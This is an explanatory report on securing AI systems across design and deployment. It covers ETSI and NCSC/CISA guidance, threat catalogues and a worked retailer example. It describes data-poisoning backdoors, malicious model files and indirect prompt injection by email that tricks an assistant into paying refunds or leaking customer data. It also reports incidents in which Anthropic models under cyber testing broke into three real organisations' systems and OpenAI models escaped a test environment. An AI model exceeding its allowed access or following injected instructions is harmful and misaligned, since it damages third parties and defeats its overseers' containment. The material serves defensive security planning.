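# Security by design for AI systems: handling design-stage and deployment-stage risks together

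## What security by design means for an AI system

Security by design means treating security as a requirement from the first decision about a system until the system is retired, instead of adding protection afterwards. The idea was developed for ordinary software, where engineers write the rules a program follows and can inspect them when something goes wrong. But an AI system learns much of its behaviour from training data, and many AI systems also take instructions in plain language from strangers. An attacker can therefore corrupt the data months before release, or send the finished product an email containing misleading instructions.

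Preventing this takes work at every stage, from deciding whether to use AI, through choosing suppliers and building, testing and running the system, to switching it off. Two parties do most of that work. A developer creates or adapts an AI model or system, and an operator puts a system into service and maintains it. A company that trains a model for its own call centre is both developer and operator.

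### Model and system

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), distinguishes machine learning models from AI systems, which people conflate in everyday speech. It defines a model as a mathematical construct that generates a prediction or inference from input data. It defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, for objectives that people have set. In practice, the model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and the system is everything that makes the file useful.

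In an insurer's claims assistant, the model reads a customer's message and produces text. The system also includes the system prompt (standing instructions for how the model should behave), the customer database, the login page, the code that sends out payments, the logs and the staff who check doubtful cases.

In US federal law, the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for its AI chapter similarly defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system and models as what the system forms from its perceptions. Recent US federal documents use "super intelligence (SI)" for AI, following an executive order of 29 September 2026 that covers the same technologies as the statutory definition, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

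Security engineers usually sort harm under confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each applies to the model and to the system separately.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information. The insurer's model would breach it by reproducing a real claimant's medical letter from its training data. The system could breach it even if the model worked perfectly, for example if the assistant showed one customer another customer's policy because its database login opens every record.

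Integrity means that nobody can make unauthorised changes, so the model and the system around it work as their makers intended. Someone might plant doctored claims in the training data so that the model approves any claim containing a certain phrase. Hidden behaviour like this, which appears only when a particular trigger is present, is called a backdoor. Someone might also raise the payout limits in the system's database, so that the model approves too much even though nobody has changed the model itself.

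Availability means the system works when people need it. The developer might lose the only good copy of the weights in a ransomware attack. Or a flood of junk requests might tie up the insurer's processors so that customers get no answer, even though the weights are safe.

*Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), puts the same aims in ordinary words. It describes a secure AI system as one that functions as intended, is available when needed and does not reveal sensitive data to unauthorised parties. ETSI has since turned the three properties into requirements for the data centres that AI systems run on. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), ETSI's specification TS 104 033 covers models,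 datasets, training and inference (running a trained model on new input). The requirements include isolating customers who share a processor from one another and recovering a training run after a failure or an attack.

Integrity is probably the hardest of the three to check in a model. NCSC and CISA recommend that developers compute a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, as soon as they have trained a model, so that whoever receives the file can confirm that nobody has altered it. The hash is useful, but it only detects changes made after training, so a model trained on poisoned data will still pass the check.

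### From 1975 to the "Secure by Design" principles

Much of the vocabulary of security by design is fifty years old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder surveyed ways of protecting stored information from unauthorised use or modification, and set out eight design principles. One of these, economy of mechanism, favours simpler designs because they are easier to test. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* compares the eight with more recent lists.

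Two other principles matter most for AI. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as needed. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless someone has granted it, so a forgotten setting leaves access blocked. Saltzer and Schroeder also used the term confinement for letting a borrowed program work on data while ensuring that it cannot release them. An insurer that runs another company's language model on its own customers' files has the same problem today.

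These principles cover what a designer should build, but not who pays when the designer ignores them, which for a long time was the customer. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, which CISA issued in April 2023 with nine partner agencies from seven countries, criticized manufacturers for relying on fixing vulnerabilities after customers had installed the product, which left customers to apply the patches at their own expense.

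The agencies wanted to move much of that burden to the manufacturer. The manufacturer of a secure-by-design product makes the customer's security a core business goal before development starts. A product that is secure by default ships with its safest settings on. CISA and its partners added that manufacturers should not charge extra for these settings, and compared security features to the seat belts in every new car. Their three principles were that manufacturers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, that they should practise "radical transparency and accountability", and that senior executives should organise the company to achieve both.

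CISA and its partners expected secure-by-design products to still have vulnerabilities. They argued for the approach because many vulnerabilities come from a fairly small set of root causes, some of which a designer can remove. For example, memory-safe programming languages prevent one family of errors, and parameterised queries, which keep a user's input separate from the commands sent to a database, prevent another.

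This reasoning applies only partly to AI. ETSI cautions that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after an organisation has applied its controls (technical or organisational measures that lower a security risk). The remaining risk is called residual risk. If ETSI is right, a designer cannot count on removing the root causes and also has to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

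The 2023 principles were voluntary. CISA issued a second version in October 2023, after what the law firm ZwillGen (2023) described as a listening tour. By CISA's count, 17 partners backed this version, including eight new international signatories, and more than 200 software manufacturers have since pledged to take specific, measurable actions. The European Union has gone further with its Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August 2026 ETSI opened the approval process for standards that vendors will have to meet under the Act.

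### Two stages, and the phases inside them

The simplest way to divide an AI system's life is at release. The design stage lasts until release and covers planning, choosing data and components, training, building and testing. The deployment stage lasts from installation to retirement and covers configuring, running, monitoring, updating and switching off the system.

NCSC, CISA and 21 other agencies published guidelines in 2023, with contributions from companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The guidelines divide the life cycle of an AI system into four phases: secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. The first two belong broadly to the design stage and the last two to the deployment stage. Retirement has no phase of its own, but decommissioning is mentioned in a parenthesis in the passage on technical debt (shortcuts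 that engineers take now and have to fix later).

ETSI treats retirement as a separate phase, which gives it five: secure design, secure development, secure deployment, secure maintenance and secure end of life. It also maps these phases onto ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terminology, where design and development are a single stage, which reduces the total to four.

The 2023 guidelines and ETSI's standard place some of the same tasks under different phases, so the phase labels can mislead. The guidelines put testing before release and plans for handling incidents under secure deployment. ETSI's standard puts both under secure development, although an organisation will use the incident plans only once the system is running. A reader who opens only the chapter named after their own phase will miss duties that fall on them.

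### Where the main attacks enter and where they do harm

A threat model is a structured account of what could be attacked, by whom, how and with what effect. Six kinds of attack appear in most threat models for AI, and NCSC and CISA describe the weaknesses behind nearly all of them. For training-data leakage and abuse of permissions, the third column gives the stage at which the weakness arises, because the attack may come much later.

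| Attack | What the attacker does | Stage at which it enters | Stage at which harm appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Inserts malicious data into training material to change how the model behaves | Design; deployment too, if the model keeps learning from its users | Deployment |
| Malicious model file | Hides harmful code in a model that others download | Design | Design, if the code runs when a developer loads the file; otherwise deployment |
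| Prompt injection | Writes text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions | Deployment | Deployment |
| Model extraction | Copies a model by questioning it many times, or by stealing its weights | Deployment for questioning; either stage for theft | Mostly deployment, often out of the owner's sight |
| Training-data leakage | Recovers private training records by way of the model | Design, when private records go into training | Deployment |
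| Abuse of permissions | Uses access that the system holds and does not need | Either stage, when someone grants the access | Deployment |

People new to AI tend not to expect a malicious model file, since weights look like mere data. NCSC and CISA advise treating third-party weights as untrusted code, because loading them can let an attacker run commands on the machine. Poisoning is slower, and ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

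Prompt injection can also be indirect, where the injected text arrives in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The insurer's assistant could encounter it in a letter attached by a claimant. The harm then depends on what the assistant is able to do, which is the last row of the table. If it can only draft replies, it may write a bad one, but if it can also send payments, it may send money it shouldn't.

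### ETSI EN 304 223, the reference standard

The ETSI document behind several of these definitions has the formal number EN 304 223. It is the most useful single yardstick for judging each step of the work, because it covers the whole life of a system and names who has to do what. Its thirteen principles fall into the five phases like this:

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks<br>2. Design for security as well as functionality and performance<br>3. Evaluate threats and manage risks<br>4. Enable human responsibility |
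| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test and evaluate |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations<br>12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

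Nine of ETSI's thirteen principles cover stages before deployment, and one covers deployment itself. The imbalance is smaller than it looks, because ETSI lists both developers and operators among those primarily responsible for eight of the nine. Developers are mainly responsible for the remaining principle, on documentation.

Each principle has numbered provisions. By the usual convention of standards, "shall" in a provision marks a requirement for anyone claiming conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation. ETSI defines the exact meanings in its Drafting Rules and does not allow "must" except in a quotation. Operators "shall" log system and user actions but "should" analyse the logs, so an organisation could conform without anyone reading them. Similarly, operators "shall" test a system before deploying it but "should" bring in independent testers.

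The standard has five stakeholder roles. Developers and system operators correspond to the two parties described at the start. Data custodians control permissions over data and look after its integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. The fifth role, affected entities, is oddly defined as people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, this would exclude a person whose claim the insurer's assistant rejects, so ETSI probably means those affected by a system they do not use. One organisation can hold several roles at once.

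EN 304 223 is based mainly on two earlier documents, the 2023 NCSC and CISA guidelines and the UK Government's Code of Practice on AI Cyber Security, as techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains. techUK, a trade association, adds that the government will update the Code to match the standard. Several of the standard's principles keep the guidelines' headings almost word for word, and its definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code".

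ETSI first published the requirements in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. It adopted the European Standard on 8 December 2025, after national standards organisations had voted on it. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* dates publication to 15 January 2026 and notes that a European Standard carries greater weight than the earlier specification. National bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security* reports, without endorsing, ETSI's claim that this is the "first globally applicable" European Standard for AI cybersecurity. A European Standard is not a law, and its requirements bind an organisation only if it claims to conform or if a contract or regulation requires it to.

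The standard's scope is also limited to systems that incorporate deep neural networks, including generative AI, whereas the 2023 guidelines covered all machine learning. ETSI did not design the standard for academics who create and test AI systems only for research and will not deploy them. This exclusion is reasonable for models that stay in the laboratory, but researchers often publish their models, and a company can download one and deploy it. The standard then covers the company's system, but the model may come without the record of training data that ETSI expects developers to keep.

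## Why the two stages have to be handled together

A company that downloads a model without its training record takes on decisions that somebody else made at the design stage. It then adds decisions of its own: which mailbox the model reads, which databases it can open, what it may do without asking anyone. The case for managing both sets of decisions as one job rests on four premises:

1. Some weaknesses enter at the design stage, and nobody can fully remove them once the system is in use.
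2. Other weaknesses do not exist until the system meets real inputs, permissions and networks.
3. The worth of a control at one stage depends on what people have done at the other.
4. Different organisations often hold the two stages, so neither sees the whole risk.

The case for handling the two stages together depends on whether controls at one stage change the value of controls at the other, and whether there is reason to think the developer and the operator won't work this out separately. It isn't enough that weaknesses arise at both stages, because each party could then do its half of the work competently without speaking to the other.

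A hypothetical retailer has an AI assistant, built on another company's language model, that reads customer emails and can issue refunds. Attackers can email the assistant as easily as customers can.

### Weaknesses that enter at design and stay

Suppose someone poisoned the training data for the retailer's model, as researchers have done in experiments, so that an odd phrase in an email makes the model approve a refund. An engineer couldn't fix this by rewriting a faulty line of code, because the behaviour is spread across the model's weights. Staff could block emails containing the phrase, but only if they knew what it was.

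Since developers may never discover the poisoning, ETSI requires them to document where public training data came from and how they used it. It also recommends recording the web address and time of collection, so that a developer who hears of a poisoning attack can check whether the bad data is in its own training set. The record helps the developer work out which models to distrust, but it does not remove the effects of the poisoning from those models.

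The premise holds for what a model has learned, but much less for the code around it. The retailer can patch its login page or rewrite its system prompt at any time. To remove a backdoor with any confidence, it needs a different model or needs the developer to retrain the current one, which is design-stage work.

Ordinary cybersecurity covers only some of these risks. ETSI treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity and wants organisations to vet outside components for AI-specific risks in line with their existing software development processes. But it also gives reasons for a separate standard, including data poisoning, indirect prompt injection and differences in how organisations manage data. The retailer's usual access controls, logs and patches would help a lot, and a company that lacks them should start there, but they don't fix problems in the model's weights.

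### Whether early fixes are cheaper

The evidence that late fixes cost far more than early ones is weaker than its reputation suggests, even though software engineers have repeated the claim for decades. It is therefore a weak basis for arguing that everyone should fix problems early.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced citations for the claim that problems get harder to fix the longer they are left. Nearly all led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or to related work. In a small survey, practising engineers still agreed more with one version of the claim, that errors in requirements cost most to fix in production, than with any of ten other rules of thumb.

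Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects that finished between 2006 and 2014. Developers on these projects logged their working time in minutes. For each defect, they also recorded the phase in which it arose and the phase in which somebody removed it. The researchers divided the time spent on removing defects by the number of defects removed, then asked whether defects of the same origin took longer to fix if they had survived longer. These are some of the median times:

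| Where the error arose | Found at the first review | Found in unit testing (each piece of code alone) | Found in system testing (the whole product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 10 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Design | 11 minutes | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Code | 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 13 minutes |

None of the differences in the table passed the researchers' statistical tests. The only difference that passed, which is outside the table, was for errors made in planning. These took a median of 24 minutes to fix in unit testing, compared with 8 minutes at the first review. This is a threefold increase, while older accounts had reported increases of between 37 and 250 times.

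This is good evidence that fix times don't always rise steeply when errors are found later, but weaker evidence that delay has no effect. The median time to fix a requirements error nearly doubled when the error lasted until system testing, and the slowest tenth of fixes took at least 126 minutes instead of 42. Fix times varied so much that these increases could be due to chance, or could be real but hard to detect.

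The sample was also favourable. Every project used the Team Software Process, a disciplined planning and review method developed and promoted by the employer of two of the researchers. Most projects were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days. Menzies and colleagues did not separate severe defects from trivial ones.

For this report, the study's biggest limit is that its data stop before delivery. They cover movement between phases of the design stage, but don't show what happens when a defect reaches deployment, where it can also hurt someone before anybody fixes it. Menzies and colleagues allow that the old rule may still hold for a system's basic architecture, because a bad early decision there may be too expensive to change.

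AI systems may be closer to that architectural case. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies and identified 31 types of technical debt in AI systems. They concluded that many of these flaws stay hidden and spread through tightly connected data pipelines, and that continuous learning and feedback loops make the original cause hard to trace. Their review did not measure the cost of late fixes, so its findings are not directly comparable with those from the 171 projects.

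The two stages have to be handled together because some early choices leave the operator with no fix to apply. This argument does not depend on early fixes being cheaper, which they are not reliably. The retailer may well correct a badly worded system prompt in five minutes after launch, at no more cost than before.

### Weaknesses that appear only in a live setting

Suppose the retailer's model is clean. It can do little harm in the developer's laboratory, where it has no tools. It becomes dangerous when the retailer connects it to a mailbox anyone can write to and to software that moves money.

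ETSI's provisions require developers and operators to address the risks of any new or changed setting, at any stage of the system's life. They must also assess the risk of each permission the AI system receives on other systems, and grant only those its function requires. If the retailer threat-models its assistant in January and lets it open attachments in March, the January threat model is out of date.

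Developers of general-purpose models can fairly object that they do not know what permissions future customers will grant. A retailer, a hospital and a games studio may all use the same model, so any list of those permissions in a threat model would be guesswork.

But many threats don't depend on how the system is used. The developer can ask who might have tampered with the training data, who might steal the weights, and whether text inside a document can override a customer's instructions. It can also write down what it assumes about use, for example that a person will approve every payment. The operator can then complete the threat model. ETSI's standard takes roughly this approach. Developers who cannot resolve a threat have to tell operators, so that operators can threat-model their own systems. Developers also have to manage the risk of functions that a system doesn't need, such as a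 model's ability to handle several kinds of input when the system uses only one. The complaint is therefore a good reason not to treat the threat model as finished at release, but developers can still start it before then.

Handing over assumptions only helps if somebody checks them against the live environment. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed a case in which nobody had done so. The company had been testing its models' ability to break into computers, using simulated networks and an outside partner, Irregular. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the test instructions stated there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online without either company knowing. During the tests, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems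 of three organisations.

The earliest incidents dated from April. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic began looking for such incidents on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, and suspended all its cyber evaluations the same day. By then the false assumption had gone uncorrected for about three months. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had got into another organisation's systems. Two of the three organisations affected had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it disclosed the incidents.

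Strictly speaking, this was a design-stage failure, because it happened during testing before release. But a test environment is a running system with network connections that somebody has to configure. Studying the model or the written instructions would not have exposed the open connection. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

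This account of the cause comes from Anthropic itself. The company has since signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an investigation with access to transcripts and staff. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes a later statement in which the company blames both operational security and "two alignment issues", meaning faults in how the models behaved. A false assumption about the network explains how the models could reach real systems, but it doesn't explain everything that followed.

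### How one stage changes the worth of controls at the other

The retailer can put rough numbers on this. All of them are invented. Each month the assistant receives 20 hostile emails, 10% of them succeed, and each success costs the retailer £5,000. The expected loss, meaning the average over many such months, is:

20 emails × 10% × £5,000 = £10,000 a month

The developer now offers extra training that would halve the success rate. Whether the retailer should pay for it depends on a setting in the refund software:

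| Setting | Loss at 10% success | Loss at 5% success | What the better model saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 lost per success | £10,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Refunds capped at £50 | £100 | £50 | £50 |

The training is the same in both rows, but at £1,000 a month it would be a bargain for a retailer without the cap and a waste of money for one with it. The cap's value also depends on the model, since it saves £9,900 a month with the original model and £4,950 with the better one. Because the three numbers are multiplied together, working out what an improvement in one is worth requires knowing the other two.

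The calculation also assumes that attackers carry on as before, but they may send more emails because email is nearly free. If 2,000 hostile emails arrive each month instead of 20, the loss with the cap returns to £10,000, and halving the success rate again saves £5,000. The retailer would therefore want a limit on total refunds as well as on each one.

The assistant can also look up names, addresses and past orders, and a hostile email might cause it to send them out. The retailer has no equivalent of the £50 setting to limit a data leak. It can stop or reclaim some payments, but it cannot recall a copied file, and the harm to customers depends on what the file contains.

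If a single success can expose the whole customer database, the second adds little, so the timing of the first matters most. At a 10% success rate, the first success comes on average with the tenth email, about two weeks in. The better model halves that rate, which moves the average to the twentieth email, about two weeks later. The chance of at least one leak in any month falls from 88% to 64% (1 − 0.9^20 and 1 − 0.95^20). Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that each email has the same chance of success, when a real attacker would learn from each failure.

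Restricting what the assistant can read would help far more. If it can open only the records of the customer whose email it is answering, a successful attack exposes one person instead of everyone. That takes work at both stages, since somebody has to build the database so that it can grant access one customer at a time, and the retailer has to use that feature. Permissions don't protect private customer records that the developer used to train the model, because the model may reveal them itself. To prevent that, the developer has to leave those records out of the training data.

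### The case for relying on deployment controls

Once the refund cap is in place, a model twice as good is worth only £50 a month, so a reader could still conclude that deployment controls provide nearly all the protection. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck took a similar view of the Anthropic incidents. "A model's own judgement is not a containment control," he told SC Media in *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, adding that authorisation has to be built into the infrastructure. His employer sells security products, but his point holds for refunds, and the retailer should set the cap before it spends anything on a better model.

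Controls used in deployment can depend on choices made in design. A cap on refunds, for example, works only if someone has built refund software with a limit that the model cannot change. Once an organisation has deployed an agent, which plans its own steps and acts through tools, meaningful controls can be much harder to add because basic decisions about its architecture are already fixed. A retailer that discovers after deployment that its assistant issues refunds through an administrator's account may have to rebuild that connection before it can cap refunds.

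Deployment controls can also be missing without anyone noticing. Anthropic had deliberately run its tests without the safeguards it puts on released models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It says this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained. Someone judged that the models could do without the safeguards because containment was in place, but it wasn't. By Anthropic's account, the safeguards would have blocked what happened.

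ETSI warns in provision 5.1.3-4 that a higher level of risk remains despite controls. It also recommends that developers and operators continuously monitor and review their infrastructure according to their risk appetite (how much risk they are willing to accept). ETSI doesn't specify what the risk is higher than, though it presumably means ordinary software, and it gives no measurement, so the warning can't settle how much risk remains for any particular system. But if the warning is right, it is unwise to rely on one strong control, whether that control is a refund cap or a carefully trained model.

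### Why neither organisation sees the whole risk

The £10,000 figure comes from multiplying three numbers, and in practice neither the model's developer nor the retailer has all three. The developer may know from its own tests how often hostile emails fool the model. The retailer can count at least some of the hostile emails it receives, and it knows what a bad refund costs.

A developer who doesn't know about the refunds may dismiss the weakness as a minor embarrassment, and a retailer who doesn't know about the 10% may see no reason to set a cap. The retailer's own system prompt, which the developer has probably never seen, may also raise or lower the 10%.

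ETSI's standard helps to get the numbers into one place. It requires ("shall") developers to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators to pass the information on to end-users. But it only recommends ("should") describing the risks, their potential impact and what to do about them, and sharing the findings of security tests. A developer could therefore conform by warning the retailer that prompt injection is possible, without mentioning that it works one time in ten. The retailer needs that figure more than the warning. Laws that divide duties between the two parties don't ensure that the retailer gets it either, unless they also require someone to share it.

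This premise is weaker when one organisation is both developer and operator, because the people who train the model can talk to the people who run the service. They may still not do so. ETSI requires data custodians inside a developer's organisation to take part in discussions about what data a system needs, which suggests that they aren't always included.

Contracts with specialists don't close the gap by themselves. Anthropic and Irregular both work on AI security, and either could probably have found the open connection beforehand by trying to load a public web page from one of the test machines. In July Anthropic wrote that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) placed the misconfiguration inside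 a third-party evaluation environment, and both descriptions can be true.

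## Deciding whether to use AI and mapping the threats

The retailer can find many of these gaps before it buys anything by writing down what the assistant is for, what could go wrong and who will be responsible for each risk. ETSI requires much of this. Provision 5.1.2-1 requires anyone deciding whether to create an AI system to assess and document the problem they want to solve, the associated AI security risks and their plans for reducing those risks. Provision 5.1.3-1 requires developers and operators to analyse and manage threats to the system.

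Neither provision sets out a method. A workable order is:

1. State the problem.
2. Ask whether the problem needs AI.
3. List what the organisation would lose if the system failed.
4. Draw the data flows.
5. Mark the trust boundaries.
6. List the attackers and their routes.
7. Rank the risks.
8. Record which risks the organisation accepts, and who accepted them.

### Stating the problem and questioning the need for AI

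"We want an AI assistant" is a poor statement of the problem because it gives the retailer nothing to compare the assistant with. A better one is "Customers wait three days for an answer to their emails." In this invented example, the retailer receives 1,000 customer emails a week, of which roughly 600 are about where a parcel is, 250 are refund requests and 150 concern something else.

NCSC and CISA want organisations to be confident that AI is the most appropriate way to do a task before they consider any AI design. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives examples of how to check this. If a chatbot only has to summarise text or judge whether a message is positive or negative, the guide suggests checking whether an algorithm built for that task would be enough, since a large language model adds complexity and risk. If a fraud detector has to give understandable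 reasons, the guide suggests using a simpler model rather than a deep neural network.

A tracking page can handle the 600 parcel questions without a model. Many of the refund requests could go through a web form, where ordinary code checks whether the order is recent enough to return. Persuasive wording in an email can't change the result of that check. This leaves perhaps 300 emails in which customers explain a problem in their own words, and language models are good at reading those.

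But reading an email and paying a refund are separate tasks. The model could draft a reply and leave staff to approve the payment. The retailer may still want automatic refunds, because drafts waiting for a busy colleague's approval would do little to shorten the three-day wait. That reason is legitimate and belongs in the assessment under 5.1.2-1. If it isn't recorded, the only explanation anyone can give a year later for letting the assistant move money may be that it did so in the supplier's demonstration.

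The alternatives have risks too. Fraudsters can fill in web forms, and tired staff approve bad refunds. The retailer should therefore compare the assistant's risks with those of the alternatives.

### From losses to trust boundaries

The retailer has decided to go ahead, so it now lists what it could lose. NCSC and CISA ask what would happen to the system, its users, the organisation and wider society if someone compromised an AI component or if the component behaved unexpectedly. The retailer could lose refund money, customers' personal details, its ability to answer customers, and customers' trust in emails bearing its name. Starting with losses helps because the list stays valid when someone invents a new attack.

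Next comes a drawing of how data moves, which fits on one page:

1. A customer's email arrives in the mailbox.
2. The assistant's software copies the email into a prompt, together with the system prompt and the customer's order history.
3. The software sends the prompt to the developer's servers, where the model runs.
4. The model returns a reply, or a request to use a tool, such as "refund order 4417".
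5. The software passes any refund request to the refund software, which instructs the payment provider.
6. The software sends the reply and writes a log entry.

The drawing should also show the training data that shaped the model before the retailer chose it, and the new versions of the model that the developer will send later. A drawing that starts at the mailbox leaves out most design-stage risks. ETSI's guide also calls for the drawing to include unused functions, such as the model's ability to read images when the assistant handles only text.

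A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted one. The retailer has four: between the public and the mailbox, between the developer and the retailer, between the assistant and the customer database, and between the assistant and the refund software.

Drawing the assistant on the trusted side of the mailbox because the retailer owns the software and pays for the model is probably the most serious mistake in the exercise. In step 2 the software joins the retailer's instructions and a stranger's email into one piece of text, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* quotes a warning that the opening for this attack "sits everywhere a model reads untrusted input". Once the model has read an outside email, the retailer should treat its output as if the sender might have written it. The retailer then relies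 on the last boundary, in front of the refund software, to protect the money.

### Where to find the attacks

Four kinds of attacker matter to the retailer: a fraudster after refunds, a thief after customer records, a current or former employee with a working login, and someone who tampers with the model or its training data upstream. For each one, the retailer traces a possible route of attack on the drawing. Public catalogues of attack techniques help, because few retailers could list the techniques from memory.

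MITRE ATLAS is a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, run by the American non-profit MITRE. It groups attack techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, which MITRE calls a tactic. This arrangement makes it easier to follow an attack from start to finish. The July 2026 data in *ATLAS* (2026) contain 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. One reconnaissance technique is reading a company's technical blog to learn which model the company uses and how its systems connect to that model, so a post by the retailer's engineers could help a fraudster.

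Each technique also has a maturity label. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines maturity as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and "Demonstrated" and "Realized" indicate stronger evidence. Reading technical blogs is "Feasible", and acquiring public datasets to prepare an attack is "Demonstrated". The broader technique of acquiring public AI material, which also covers software and model settings, is "Realized". A retailer with only an afternoon for this work could start with the "Realized" techniques.

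The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, most recently in 2025 (AI 100-2 E2025). ETSI's standard refers to the older 2023 edition. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the life-cycle stage they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists NIST's main categories as evasion (inputs crafted to make a model err), poisoning, privacy attacks and abuse. The taxonomy is less useful than ATLAS for the refund software, but it helps the retailer work out what an attacker needs to know or control. A fraudster needs only an email account, whereas poisoning the model requires some way into the developer's training data.

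The third source is OWASP, an open community of security specialists that ranks the most important risks. On 3 August, OWASP (2026) published its current list for applications built on large language models. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection comes first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and then excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than its job requires. A single email could cause all three problems in the retailer's assistant. A separate OWASP list from December 2025 covers agents. OWASP maintains both lists, and the retailer needs both because its assistant is an agent built on a language model.

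OWASP says the August ranking draws on thousands of real incidents, but prompt injection ranks first even though few incidents of it are recorded. According to Invicti, OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which defences prevent incidents. This may be right, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare. The retailer should therefore rank prompt injection by what a hostile email could do to its own system.

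None of the catalogues is complete. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) gathers 93 threats from the research literature, ATLAS and a database of AI incidents. It identifies several that ATLAS did not then include, such as stealing models through commercial interfaces. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scores 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems of several cooperating agents. The best, from OWASP, scored 65.3%. That score deserves little weight because generative AI drafted the threats and a single specialist did the first review. The paper also states that no framework covers most of any one category of threat, which seems inconsistent with a score of 65.3%.

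### What STRIDE misses

Security engineers had methods for mapping threats long before language models. One is STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of six threats to consider for each part of a system diagram: faking an identity (spoofing), altering data (tampering), denying having done something (repudiation), reading data without permission (information disclosure), stopping the service (denial of service) and gaining unauthorized powers (elevation of privilege).

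The hostile refund email is hard to identify using STRIDE. The sender uses their own account, so there is no spoofing, and nobody alters the email in transit. The refund software receives a valid request from a program that has permission to make it. An analyst could classify the attack as elevation of privilege, because the customer has in effect gained the assistant's power to pay refunds, but only if they already knew that text can command a model, which STRIDE does not cover.

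Data poisoning is a kind of tampering, but it can happen months earlier at another company, outside the part of the system that most diagrams show. Membership inference is a kind of information disclosure in which an attacker works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The attacker asks only permitted questions and studies the answers, so checking access rights won't detect the attack.

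ETSI's guide recommends a template based on STRIDE or a similar method, filled in with threats from ATLAS or from OWASP's AI Exchange, another catalogue. This combination makes sense because the analyst uses STRIDE to examine every part of the drawing and the catalogues to identify the attacks to look for there. The guide goes too far, however, when it says that traditional threat models cannot account for such attacks. Dropping STRIDE would also be a mistake, since conventional attacks, such as logging in with a stolen staff password, can do as much damage as a malicious prompt.

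The wording of ETSI's standard could also mislead the retailer. Provision 5.1.3-1 lists data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion (inferring sensitive training data from a model's outputs) as examples of AI-specific attacks to cover. All three concern training data, and the retailer has not trained a model. The words "such as" introduce the examples, so the list is open, but a retailer that considered only the named attacks would overlook prompt injection, the attack most likely to cost it money.

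### The retailer's threat table

The table puts the results in one place, with the highest-ranked risks first. The control columns give only a short label for each remedy.

| Entry point | Stage of origin | Effect | Design control | Deployment control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email asking for other customers' details | Both: the database login is too broad, and the email arrives in use | Assistant sends out personal data | Database that can grant access one customer at a time | Turn that feature on; alert staff to unusual lookups | Data protection manager |
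| Email telling the model to pay a refund | Deployment | Retailer pays refunds it does not owe | Refund limits that the model cannot change | Set limits per refund and per day | Finance manager |
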